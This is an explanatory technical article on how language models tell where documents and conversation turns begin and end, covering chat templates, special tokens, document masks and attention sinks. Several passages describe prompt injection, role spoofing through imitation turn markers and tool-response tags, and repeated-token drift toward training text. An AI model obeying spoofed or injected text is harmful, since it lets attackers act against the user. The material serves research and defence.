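# How language models infer where one document or conversation ends and another begins

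## How a conversation becomes one stream of tokens

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a sequence of text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do software agents that browse the web or edit files for people. In a conversation, the developer writes standing instructions, the user writes messages, the system fetches web pages and files, and the model adds replies. The model receives all of this as a single sequence and has to infer where each part starts and ends and who wrote it. An agent that mistakes a sentence on a web page for a request from its user may act on it.

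*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compares this with how people tell their own thoughts from somebody else's speech, which they do without effort because thoughts do not arrive through the ears. A language model receives everything through one channel, including its own earlier output. If a developer deletes an earlier exchange from the sequence, the model has no record that it happened.

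### Tokens, attention and activations

The sequence consists of tokens, the units of text a model reads, which are often words or pieces of words. A program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number, its id. Alibaba's Qwen models are a useful running example because their format is public. In Qwen's *Key Concepts*, "tokenization" splits into "token" and "ization", and one token covers roughly three to four characters of English. Qwen's vocabulary holds 151,643 ordinary tokens, which together can represent any text.

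Most current language models are transformers, networks that turn each token id into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. The vectors that the network computes for a token at each layer are the token's activations. At first they encode little more than which token it is, and later layers add information from the context.

Attention brings in context. For each token, the layer scores that token and every token before it, then converts the scores into weights that sum to one. This conversion, called the softmax, raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer then takes a weighted average of information from those tokens and adds it to the token's own vector. Because attention in these models excludes later tokens, the vector for a word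 in the middle of a web page can include information from the marker that opens the page but not from the one that closes it.

This machinery represents each token's position in the sequence but not who wrote it. Developers therefore have to mark the boundaries between different authors' text in the sequence itself.

### Markers and chat templates

Special tokens mark where documents and conversation turns begin and end. Each has its own id, which only the software around the model should insert. Many models, though not Qwen, have a beginning-of-sequence token that opens every input. An end-of-text token closes a document. Qwen's has the id 151643, the first number after the ordinary vocabulary. It follows each document in pretraining (the first stage of training, on a huge body of text), where one training sequence may hold several unrelated documents. Chat models also need a token that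 starts a turn and another that ends it, which in Qwen have the ids 151644 and 151645. When the model produces the turn-end token, the software stops generating and returns the reply.

Labelled turns are older than the special tokens. According to Ye and colleagues, GPT-3 in 2020 might respond to the question "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?", because it was continuing the text. People learned to write "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. That worked because the training text contained plenty of dialogue, in which an answer tends to follow such a label. With ChatGPT, in 2022, OpenAI had software insert the labels so that users didn't have to.

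OpenAI publicly named the format Chat Markup Language, or ChatML, in March 2023, when it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to outside developers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* described the new input as a sequence of messages with metadata, which the model still received as a sequence of tokens. According to Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on special tokens that delimit the parts of the prompt. This training matters because a model never trained on a given marker has no basis for treating it as a boundary.

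A chat template is a fixed set of rules for turning a list of messages into one token sequence with boundary and role markers. There is no common standard. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's library for running open models, compares two models derived from the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct puts each user message between a pair of instruction tags and leaves the assistant's text unlabeled, while Zephyr-7B starts every message with a marker for the speaker. Either model performs much worse with the wrong markers.

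### One exchange, as a list and as a stream

Suppose a developer builds an assistant for a town library on Qwen3. The application stores the conversation as a list of entries, each with a role and some content. The first entry, with the role "system", holds the developer's instruction to answer in one sentence. The second is a user's question about when the library closes today. The third is the assistant's call to a function that fetches the opening hours, and the fourth, with the role "tool", holds the text the function returned. The assistant has not yet answered the user. Qwen3's template turns the list into the following stream.

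| Entry in the list | What the template writes, in order |
|---|---|
| System message | turn-start marker, the word "system", line break, the instruction and a description of the available function, turn-end marker, line break |
| User message | turn-start marker, the word "user", line break, the question, turn-end marker, line break |
| Assistant's function call | turn-start marker, the word "assistant", line break, the call between two tool-call tags, turn-end marker, line break |
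| Tool result | turn-start marker, the word "user", line break, the opening hours between two tool-response tags, turn-end marker, line break |
| Answer still to come | turn-start marker, the word "assistant", line break |

The model receives the right-hand column as one unbroken sequence of ids. The last entry is a header with nothing after it, which prompts the model to reply. Hugging Face warns that without this header, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. When reasoning is switched on, the model first writes its reasoning between another pair of tags in the same assistant turn.

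On the public page of Qwen's Qwen3-8B model, a contributor printed the token ids for a short chat that opens with the user message "Hello assistant". The message becomes 151644, 872, 198, 9707, 17847, 151645, 198. These ids stand for the turn-start marker, the word "user", a line break, the two words of the message, the turn-end marker and another line break. Only the two markers are special tokens. The role name comes from the ordinary vocabulary, so anyone who types "user" at the start of a line can produce the same id that the header contains. The word "assistant" has the id 77091 in the reply's header and 17847 in the user's message, but only because a space precedes it in the message.

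Qwen treats tool results as special user messages and gives them the role name "user" in the stream, so only the tool-response tags separate what a website returned from what a person asked.

### Roles, rank and prompt injection

A role is a label that identifies a message's source to the model. The common roles are system, user, assistant, the assistant's reasoning, and tool. Developers added the last two as needs arose. The tool role was first used to return the results of simple function calls, and later became the channel through which agents receive everything from outside. Ye and colleagues point out that each role also carries an expectation about how to treat the text. The model should treat user text as a request to act on. It may trust its own earlier reasoning and build on its conclusions. It should treat tool output as information rather than as commands.

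When instructions conflict, developers want models to follow the instruction hierarchy, a trained rule under which system messages outrank user messages and user messages outrank tool output. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) credits the scheme to Eric Wallace and colleagues (2024). It explains that early chat models had learned to follow instructions but had not been trained in which ones to follow. This left them open to prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker sends the user an email containing a sentence that asks the agent reading it to transfer money to a certain account.

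The hierarchy helps only if the model assigns each piece of text to the right source. An attacker can try to persuade the model to ignore the ranking, for instance by inventing an emergency. The attacker can also make the email look like a message from the user, which Edelman and colleagues call role spoofing. Even a model that has learned the hierarchy perfectly will obey the email if it mistakes the text for the user's.

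### Reading a role from the activations

Researchers can ask a model which role it has assigned to a token, but the model also generates that answer, so it can be manipulated in the same way. They usually use a linear probe instead, which is a simple classifier that predicts one property from the model's activations. For each possible role, the probe multiplies the numbers in a token's activation vector by a set of learned weights and adds up the products. The probe predicts the role with the highest total, and a softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

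Ye and colleagues trained such probes on hundreds of snippets of web text with no inherent speaker, such as an advertisement for a barbecue class. They wrapped each snippet in every role's tags in turn, recorded the middle-layer activations, excluding those of the tags themselves, and trained the probe to identify which tags surrounded a token. The text had to be neutral because user messages in real conversations tend to be questions, and a probe trained on them could score well by detecting questions, which would reveal little about tags. Edelman and colleagues went further and trained probes on whole mock conversations whose messages were random tokens.

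If a probe succeeds on fresh text, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. To find out whether the model's later layers use that information, a researcher has to change the input or the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because the activations may contain the information in a form that no weighted sum can extract. The method also works better for some roles than others. User and assistant text separated cleanly in every model that Ye and colleagues tested, but reasoning text did so less often.

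### The same marker in two encodings

Anybody can type the characters of a boundary marker into a message or put them on a web page. The tokenizer determines what the model then receives. In Qwen3, the turn-start marker is twelve characters long. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that these characters can reach the model as one reserved id or as six ordinary tokens, split as any other unusual string would be. (Six is the standard split; they count 90 possible ones.) Both versions decode to the same text, so they look identical in the server's logs, but the model starts from different vectors. How much this affects behaviour varies between model families.

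Special tokens are markers intended never to appear inside a message's content. Edelman and colleagues say they never can, but that is true only where the software splits any marker text that arrives from outside. Zhan and colleagues found that version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a common program for serving open models, converted marker text inside user messages and tool results into the reserved ids. Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option that splits such text, but it covers only tokens that the model's configuration flags as special. In a tokenizer listing that a user posted on the company's forum, in *How to understand the special tokens?*, Qwen's turn markers have that flag but its tool-response tags do not. The option therefore does not protect the tags that separate tool output from the user's words.

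### A rule that always gives the right role

If the software keeps true markers out of message content, the model can tell who wrote a token from the role name after the most recent true turn-start marker. Imitation markers and false role names inside a message don't change the result, because imitation markers have different token ids from true ones. This method also requires a template that gives every source its own role name. Qwen3's template labels tool results "user", so the model also has to check for the tool-response tags.

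Edelman and colleagues show that a transformer with two layers, far smaller than any commercial model, can carry out the rule. Their construction covers a simplified format in which the model, while it writes a reply, must work out whether it is answering a user or a tool. In the first layer every token puts almost all its attention on the token just before it. A role name thereby acquires a record of whether a true start marker came immediately before. In the second layer, the reply's tokens look back over the whole sequence, and three things raise the score of an earlier position:

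- a fixed bonus if the token is the word for "user" or "tool";
- the same bonus again if its record shows a true start marker;
- a small amount for each place further along in the sequence, so that later positions beat earlier ones.

A genuine role name receives the bonus twice, and every other position receives it at most once. Edelman and colleagues set the bonus at twice the largest advantage that lateness can give, so a false role name cannot outscore a genuine one by being closer to the reply. Among genuine role names, the latest scores highest, and the layer returns +1 for a user or −1 for a tool. The search skips the model's own header, which has neither value. They prove that the sign is correct at every point of the reply, for any conversation up to a chosen length, whatever text an attacker has placed inside the messages.

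A model can therefore do the task, but the same proof gives a reason to doubt that models learn to do it this way. One number in the construction sets how much an imitation marker counts as a start. At zero the network ignores imitations, and at one it follows them and reports whatever role the attacker wrote. The two networks compute identical values throughout a conversation without imitations, so training on such conversations cannot favour the safe one. A third setting ignores role names and judges by vocabulary, adding up how much more typical each nearby word is of users than of tools. It is also nearly always right, given enough text and a clear enough difference in vocabulary. The paper does not prove which setting training would arrive at.

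Large models have many more such options. In ordinary conversations, the marker, role name, writing style and message order nearly always indicate the same source, so a model could answer correctly from any of them. This leaves open which of these cues models use.

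## What training shows a model about where texts and turns end

The cues a model uses to detect boundaries depend on what its training rewarded. Pretraining uses documents joined end to end, and chat training uses conversations in a fixed template. Both contain boundaries, but the two stages reward different responses to them.

### How documents share a sequence

Training runs most efficiently on sequences of one fixed length, such as 8,192 tokens, but documents range from a few words to whole books. Developers therefore join several unrelated documents into one sequence, which is called packing. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes the common procedure. Software draws documents at random from the whole collection, writes an end-of-text token after each one, and keeps adding documents until the sequence is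 full. It then cuts the last document to fit.

In a variant, the software joins the documents before slicing them, so a long document can continue in the next sequence. The Beam model's developers do this with slices of about 16,000 tokens. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they put a single end-of-text token at each document's true end. A marker at the end of every slice would teach the model that documents often stop mid-sentence. Some developers put a start token before each document, though *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) points out that one of the two markers is normally enough.

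At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. Suppose a sequence holds a recipe followed by a football report. Within the recipe, an earlier "flour" makes "butter" more likely, so attending to it lowers the loss. The recipe doesn't help predict the football report, because the software drew the two documents at random. If the model keeps assigning high probability to cooking terms, it has less left for football terms. Giving "goal" a probability of 2% instead of 4% raises the loss on that token by 0.69, the natural logarithm of two. Over many such joins, training pushes the model to discount text before the latest end-of-text token.

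The change of subject gives the model much the same information as the separator between documents, but a few words later. A model that ignored the separator and discounted text unrelated to the current sentence would do nearly as well, except on the opening words of each document, before the new subject is apparent. Random packing almost always supplies both cues together, so low loss is not enough to tell which one the model relies on.

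### The document mask

Developers can also block attention between documents altogether, using a document mask. Number the documents in a sequence, and let doc(i) be the number of the document that contains position i, as *Regret Pre-training* (2026) does. The mask is then:

M(i, j) = 1 if j ≤ i and doc(i) = doc(j), and 0 otherwise.

Token i may attend to token j only if M(i, j) is 1. Otherwise, the layer replaces the attention score with minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. In the earlier example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, if the first token belongs to a previous document, its weight drops to zero and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27.

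The condition j ≤ i holds in ordinary language models with or without a document mask. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, drop this condition in one training stage because their model fills in missing words using text on both sides. They keep the same-document condition, which they found mattered more than the other training adjustments they tried.

The table applies the mask to three tiny documents, "Shop closed", "Boil two eggs" and "Goal", counting each word as one token.

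| Position | Token | Document | Attends to, without the mask | Attends to, with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | closed | 1 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| 3 | end-of-text | 1 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| 4 | Boil | 2 | 1–4 | 4 |
| 5 | two | 2 | 1–5 | 4–5 |
| 6 | eggs | 2 | 1–6 | 4–6 |
| 7 | end-of-text | 2 | 1–7 | 4–7 |
| 8 | Goal | 3 | 1–8 | 8 |
| 9 | end-of-text | 3 | 1–9 | 8–9 |

The mask cuts the number of permitted pairs from 45 to 19. With the mask, replacing "Shop closed" with any other two words does not change the model's predictions from positions 4 to 7. Since the first document cannot affect those predictions, the model never has to learn during training to ignore a previous document.

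The model still learns to predict the end-of-text token, because that token is the right answer after "closed" and "eggs", but it hardly learns how to read on past one. Only the prediction made at position 3 depends on the first end-of-text token, and the right answer there is "Boil", which nothing in the first document could suggest. At most, the model learns which words commonly open a document. Beam's developers prevent even that by leaving each new document's first token out of the loss. They also restart the position numbering at each document.

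### A controlled comparison

Zhao and colleagues ran the early controlled study of this choice. GPT-3's developers had packed documents without a mask for speed, and most open training software used the same method. To measure how this affected quality, Zhao and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch, each on the same 150 billion tokens of web pages, Wikipedia articles, code, books and scientific papers. They trained one set of models on sequences of 2,048 tokens and another on sequences of 8,192.

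Three versions had no mask. Their sequences combined random documents, random documents from a single source such as Wikipedia, or similar documents matched by keyword search. The fourth version had a document mask. The table gives the results in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 9 is equivalent to choosing among nine equally likely tokens. The test presented each document on its own.

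| Training sequences | Perplexity, 2,048 tokens | Perplexity, 8,192 tokens | Classifying texts from examples, 8,192 tokens | Answering factual questions from memory, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents, no mask | 9.17 | 9.07 | 62.4% | 8.0% |
| Same source, no mask | 8.83 | 8.85 | 66.0% | 7.9% |
| Similar documents, no mask | 8.55 | 8.29 | 69.5% | 8.2% |
| Document mask | 8.41 | 8.08 | 71.2% | 11.0% |

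The mask lowered perplexity by about 8% at the shorter length and 11% at the longer one, compared with random packing. Code benefited most, with perplexity falling from 7.50 to 5.01 at the longer length. The mask slowed training by 4% when implemented with attention software that handles documents of different lengths efficiently, and by 32% and 52% in two simpler implementations.

All of this concerns fairly small models. Zhao and colleagues warn that larger ones, trained for longer, might give different results.

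### Evidence that models use the end-of-text token

Zhao and colleagues tested more directly how unmasked models treat a boundary, which a better score with the mask does not show. They joined two unrelated documents and replaced the end-of-text token between them with a line break. Perplexity rose by 14.6% for the model trained on random documents, 15.3% for the same-source model and 13.5% for the similar-documents model, but fell by 0.7% for the model trained with a mask.

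This is good evidence that the unmasked models had learned to use the token. During training, the masked model could never attend to the earlier document after an end-of-text token, and it did no worse without the token. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. A line break normally signals that the same document continues, so part of the increase may come from the misleading line break rather than the missing token.

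Even with the token separating the documents, the unmasked models gave on average 45–52% of their attention to the unrelated document as far into the new one as its 256th token. That figure probably overstates the unrelated document's influence, because it includes attention to the first token of the input, which tends to be high whatever that token is.

Although the masked model never learned to ignore a previous document, it gave less attention to the unrelated document than any of the unmasked models did when the separator was a line break. In another test, each question came with 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer. When that document was near the beginning or in the middle, the masked model and the similar-documents model tended to be more accurate than the other two. A model can apparently learn to pick out relevant text within single documents and then apply the skill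 across several. But recognising a boundary is a different skill, and the end-of-text token made little difference to the masked model, which suggests that it lacked this skill.

Boundaries inside documents give related evidence. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, deleted headings such as chapter titles and measured how well five pretrained models predicted the prose that followed. The models predicted it less well without the headings, but changing only the headings' notation made no difference. The models were evidently responding to a visible announcement of a new part, whatever symbols marked it. A chapter title also hints at what the chapter contains, so losing that hint may explain some of the decline.

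### What model makers do

Meta used a document mask to train its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the mask had limited impact in standard pretraining but was important in later training on very long sequences. This difference is plausible given how short most web documents are relative to those sequences. In a sample of web text used in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), the average document was 1,243 tokens long. A sequence of 8,192 tokens holds six or seven documents of that length, while one of 131,072 holds about 105. Without a mask, a token near the end of the longer sequence can attend to around a hundred unrelated documents.

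"Limited impact" is hard to reconcile with the 8–11% improvement that Zhao and colleagues measured. Perhaps larger models with more training learn to discount earlier documents without a mask, so adding one helps them less. This is a guess, since neither comparison varied model size while holding everything else constant.

Smaller comparisons have mostly favoured the mask. *KORMo* (2025), which describes an open Korean and English model, compares masking methods on English text. The average benchmark score was 44.48% with the mask and 43.38% without, and the developers adopted it. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), which mixes different encodings of text in one sequence, also reports better performance when attention stays within each document.

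The Chinese developer DeepSeek packed documents without a mask when training DeepSeek-V3, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes packing with one. The change fits Meta's experience, since DeepSeek-V4's training sequences grow from about 4,000 tokens to a million.

Models now in use therefore differ in what pretraining taught them about the end-of-text token. Pretraining gave DeepSeek-V3, but not Llama 3, a reason to learn that earlier text stops being useful after the token. A finding about how one model treats this token may not apply to another.

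### When the previous document helps

The case for the mask assumes that neighbouring documents are unrelated, but developers can also group related documents together. *In-context Pretraining* (2023) was an early argument for doing this, so that a model could learn from one document while predicting the next. It reported gains in reading comprehension and in learning from examples in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that grouping similar documents worked better than grouping random ones, but that the mask usually worked better than either. The main exception was HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining facts from several passages. With 8,192-token sequences, the model trained on similar documents scored 14.5% on this test, and the masked model scored 12.6%.

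Kim and colleagues found conditions in which the mask does harm. They trained 300-million-parameter models on repeated passes over only 200 million tokens of web text. On this text alone, the mask helped. They then added several paraphrases of every page, written by a larger model. When they shuffled the paraphrases among the other documents, the mask made no difference beyond random variation. Placing all the paraphrases of a page next to the original, and letting the model attend across them, worked better than shuffling. They estimated that 32 shuffled paraphrases per page helped as much as having 1.48 times the original data, and 32 adjacent ones as much as having 1.64 times. Removing the mask also helped a lot on naturally related documents, such as groups of news articles, but only when the model read the data more than once.

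These adjacent paraphrases still have end-of-text tokens between them, but the text before each token is an excellent guide to the text after it, so a model should learn to keep using the earlier text. Kim and colleagues measured prediction and benchmark scores, not whether models do this, but the inference is strong because ignoring the earlier paraphrases would raise the loss. A model should learn to disregard what came before an end-of-text token only if the training data make that useful for prediction.

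Trillion Labs applied the same idea to languages. Its *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes sequences that each contain documents in at least two languages, typically English and Korean, with attention allowed between them. This is intended to help the model transfer knowledge from plentiful English text to scarcer Korean text. The model performs well in Korean for the amount of Korean it read. The company credits attention between languages for the gains, but none of its ablations (experiments that change one ingredient at a time) isolates that effect. They cover data quality, data diversity and vocabulary size. KORMo's developers named the method as a direction for future work.

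### Learning to end a turn

A base model, which has been pretrained but not trained for chat, learns to continue documents. Pretraining scores it on every token, so it learns from transcripts to write the questions as well as the answers. Given a question labeled "User:" followed by the label "Assistant:", it may answer well and then write another "User:" line with a new question, because transcripts usually continue that way. Generation would stop if the model produced an end-of-text token, but in its training data that token marks the end of the whole transcript rather than the end of a turn.

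Chat training changes which tokens the model is scored on. The *Trillion 7B Technical Report* says that Trillion Labs fine-tuned its model on about 800,000 pairs of prompts and responses and applied the loss only to the responses. Trained this way, the library assistant described earlier reads the developer's instruction, the user's question and the opening hours without being scored on predicting them, but it is scored on each token of the function call and the final answer. For the model to learn when to stop, the developer also has to score the turn-end marker after each of these. Once the answer is complete, that marker is the only correct next token, and any probability the model gives to a further sentence or a new question raises its loss.

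Models do not always learn to end texts reliably. *Semantics of the Unwritten* (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write essays that finish with an end token, but only 76.41% of the generated essays did so. Adding a special token at the end of every paragraph raised the share to 93.07%, apparently because learning to end paragraphs helped the model end essays.

The model also has to respond differently to the turn-end marker than to the end-of-text token. If its training documents were packed at random without a mask, it does best to discount everything before an end-of-text token. At the end of a user's turn, it has to switch from reading to answering while still using the whole question. This may be one reason to give the two boundaries separate tokens, as Qwen does.

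The only turn endings that chat training directly teaches the model to produce are its own. The software writes the markers around user messages and tool results, and the loss excludes them, so the model learns about those boundaries only to the extent that they help it predict the reply. When the wording of a message already makes its source obvious, the markers add little, and training does little to make the model depend on them. This follows from how the loss works, but the experiments on end-of-text tokens cannot confirm it, because they used pretrained models and whole documents.

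In ordinary chat data, the template also puts every marker in its proper place, so the training data never contains a real turn-start marker in the middle of a user's message, or a user's message without one. As with Edelman and colleagues' two-layer network, such training does almost nothing to make a model treat the markers as decisive rather than as one hint among several. Researchers can test which it does with inputs where the marker indicates one source and the rest of the text indicates another.

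## How a model recognises the start of its input, and what repetition does to it

A model can detect the start of its input without a marker. The first token has no earlier text to attend to, and this alone gives it unusual activations. In some models, researchers have traced this process to individual neurons. They have also found that a long run of one repeated token can trigger the same process in the middle of a text.

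### Attention sinks

Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and have their own learned weights. In most language models, many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* measured sinks in Meta's Llama 3.1 models. In the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, 78% of heads gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average, compared with 46% of heads in the smallest, with 8 billion.

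Attention heads often put much of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. This is partly because softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. Every later token can attend to the first one, and doing so changes little because the vector that heads take from it is small. One head in Google's Gemma 7B responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, which leaves the text's vectors almost unchanged. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed the requirement that weights sum to one, and the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to about 2% in a model with a billion parameters.

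### How Llama 2 finds the first token

Llama 2 has no direct record of a token's position in the sequence, because its position encoding affects only the attention scores, based on the distance between two tokens. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found that the model identifies the first token in two stages.

The model starts to recognise the beginning of its input in the first attention layer. Heads in this layer tend to score earlier tokens above the current token, so an ordinary token takes in mostly information from earlier text. The first token has no earlier text, so it gives all its attention to itself. As a result, the layer produces clearly different vectors for first tokens and later tokens.

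The second stage involves neurons, the units of a small network that each layer applies to every token's vector after attention. A neuron responds to a particular pattern in the vector and adds another pattern to it. Neuron 912 in Llama 2's first layer perfectly separates first tokens from later ones. In the second layer, neurons 7890 and 10411 add very large values to the first token's vector, and heads in later layers then give that token high attention.

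To find these neurons, Yona and colleagues ranked candidates by how much they added to the beginning-of-sequence token's vector, then set their outputs to zero. The vector shrank sharply, and so did the vectors of tokens repeated 1,200 times. The same neurons therefore cause the large activations in both cases. They found similar neurons in three other models.

| Model | Layer containing the neurons | Neurons | Copies of a token needed to create a sink |
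|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | Third | 7003 | 450 |
| Llama 2 7B | Second | 7890, 10411 | 1,000 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Second | 7310, 8572 | 1,200 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Second | 198, 2427 | 4,000 |

The details of the first stage were specific to Llama 2, but a later experiment supports the general idea. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prevented one token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it, without changing what later tokens could attend to. The token became a new sink in both Llama 2 and Llama 3. Li, Jiang and colleagues also independently identified neuron 7890 from its unusually large weights.

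This is strong evidence that a model treats a token as a beginning when the token can attend only to itself. A document mask puts the first token of every document in that position, so a model trained with one probably encounters many such beginnings in each training sequence. In ordinary use, no mask separates documents, so only the first token of the whole input has nothing else to attend to.

The token's identity matters much less. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models at the start of an input. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens had very large activations there, but they rarely did in later positions. Full stops and line breaks are partial exceptions, because they attend heavily to themselves in the early layers and so resemble first tokens.

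### Why repetition looks like a beginning

Suppose an input has a prefix of k tokens followed by n copies of a one-token word, and the last copy attends equally to every token. The prefix then receives k/(k + n) of the attention. With k = 10, that share is half after 10 copies and about 2% (10/510) after 500.

The other 98% goes to the copies. In the first layer they all contribute the same vector, because the position encoding affects the scores but not the information the head takes from each token. The average of 500 identical vectors is that same vector, so the last copy ends up with nearly the result it would get by attending only to itself, as a first token does. Ordinary text doesn't have this effect because, as Li and colleagues point out, averaging many different vectors evens out their differences.

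Yona and colleagues prove that the result also holds when attention scores are unequal, as they are in real models. Their theorem concerns a fixed prefix followed by repeated copies of one token. As the number of copies grows, the model's representation of the last copy approaches its representation of that token as the only input. For a single layer, the difference is at most a constant times k/n, so doubling the number of copies halves this bound. The constant depends on how unequal the scores can be. The theorem covers any number of layers, but it does not give the number of copies needed to bring the two representations close in a given model.

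To test whether this happens at practical lengths, the researchers gave Llama 2 a beginning-of-sequence token, a short prefix and 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla". They compared the first attention layer's output with its output for the same word alone. The two clearly converged, well within the length of text the model can read.

Gu and colleagues tested models on inputs made of one repeated token. On natural text, 92% of Llama 2's heads had an attention sink on the first token, as did 99% of Llama 3's and 97% of Mistral's. On the repeated token, the figure was zero for all three models. Every copy had the large activations of a first token, so the heads divided their attention among the copies. GPT-2 XL still had sinks in 62% of its heads, compared with 77% on natural text. It adds a different vector at each position, so it can distinguish copies that the other models represent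 identically.

### Drift, and a correction

After enough repetition, the model treats a point in the middle of the text as a beginning, and its output can drift to unrelated text. Yona and colleagues credit Milad Nasr and colleagues with first describing this, in 2023, in models that included ChatGPT. In one of Yona and colleagues' tests, the open model Pythia-12B went from a repeated word to an explanation of 3D printing that closely paraphrased a web page in its training data.

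A model would be expected to drift like this if it had lost track of the request and was starting a new document. However, Yona and colleagues could not explain how sinks lead a model to reproduce training text. Some words did not create sinks in Llama 2, no matter how often they were repeated. Sinks can also form without exact repetition, because Llama 2's first layer handles certain groups of different tokens alike, so a filter that looks only for repeated words would miss some cases.

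The proposed correction stops the neurons from responding anywhere except at the true start. For Llama 2, it records neuron 7890's value at the second token of the prompt, where the value is normally low, and copies it to every later position, leaving the first token's value unchanged. The correction prevents the neuron from creating new sinks while the model writes its reply. The only evidence that it works is a few examples in which it curbed the drift.

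Yona and colleagues call the correction's effect on performance negligible. On five standard benchmarks, Llama 2's scores changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 percentage points. Llama 1 lost 1.83 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and hardly changed on the other four. Mistral lost between 0.48 and 1.11 points on every benchmark, which suggests a small but real decline in performance. The correction also leaves the first stage unchanged, so the first attention layer still responds to a long repetition as if it were the start of the input.

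### How training shapes the sink

A model can recognise the start of its input by position, as Llama 2 does, or learn to rely on a particular token that always appears there. To see how training affects this, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* compared small models (120 million parameters) whose training data differed in how documents shared a sequence and where the beginning-of-sequence token appeared. The training data always had an end-of-text token after each document. The table counts a head as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average.

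| Document mask in training | Beginning-of-sequence token in training | Test input | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | Text alone | 65% | 2.70 |
| No | Always first in the sequence | Token, then text | 91% | 2.69 |
| No | Always first in the sequence | Text alone | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Yes | None | Text alone | 28% | 2.67 |
| Yes | Before each document | Token, then text | 83% | 2.67 |
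| Yes | Before each document | Text alone | 50% | 2.68 |
| Yes | Always first in the sequence | Token, then text | 91% | 2.67 |
| Yes | Always first in the sequence | Text alone | 0% | 7.78 |

The models trained with the same token at the start of every sequence came to depend on it. Removing it eliminated the sinks and, without a mask, raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 (perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900). The other models formed sinks on whatever token came first.

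Larger models also differ in how much they depend on the beginning-of-sequence token. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the token from the input to Llama 3.1 8B, and the share of heads with a sink stayed at 95% from the third layer onwards. In Mistral 7B, the share fell from 88% to 2%. Mistral's loss fell slightly, so removing the sink does not always do the damage seen in the small models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 models tested had very large activations only when the token was present, while Gemma 3 had weaker ones without it.

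### Models of 2025 and 2026

Sinks persist in newer models. Sun and colleagues found very large activations for almost any first token in models including Qwen3 (2025). *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found a sink on the first token in the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, also from 2025, especially in the middle layers. The sink appears even though gpt-oss models give each head a learned score that can absorb unused attention, which might have made a sink on the first token unnecessary.

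*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a model in which each token attends only to selected blocks of text. Nothing forced the model to select the opening block, but every head shown in two sampled layers gave the first token a substantial share of its attention. Adding a learned score like the one in gpt-oss to a smaller test model did not fully remove the effect.

Another design, gated attention, lets the model scale down a head's output when that output is not useful. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and found that adding a gate to each head, controlled by the current token's vector, eliminated the sinks. The result may depend on the training set-up. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that a gate halved the largest activations but changed attention to the first token by no more than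 the normal variation between training runs.

A model without sinks could still confuse repetition with the start of its input. As long as a layer averages with softmax weights, many copies of a token will outweigh a short prefix, even if no later neuron amplifies the result. Yona and colleagues' neuron experiments do not include models newer than Llama 3, so it is less certain how newer models respond internally to long repetitions. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash still drifted when repeating a word, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini kept repeating it. Outsiders cannot inspect either model's activations, so these results do not show whether sinks were responsible.

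### From repeated words to repeated markers

The convergence theorem applies to any token, including a boundary marker, so a long enough unbroken run of one marker must come to resemble that marker alone at the start of an input. The theorem does not cover markers separated by text, as they are in a conversation, and it does not predict what a model will do after only a few copies.

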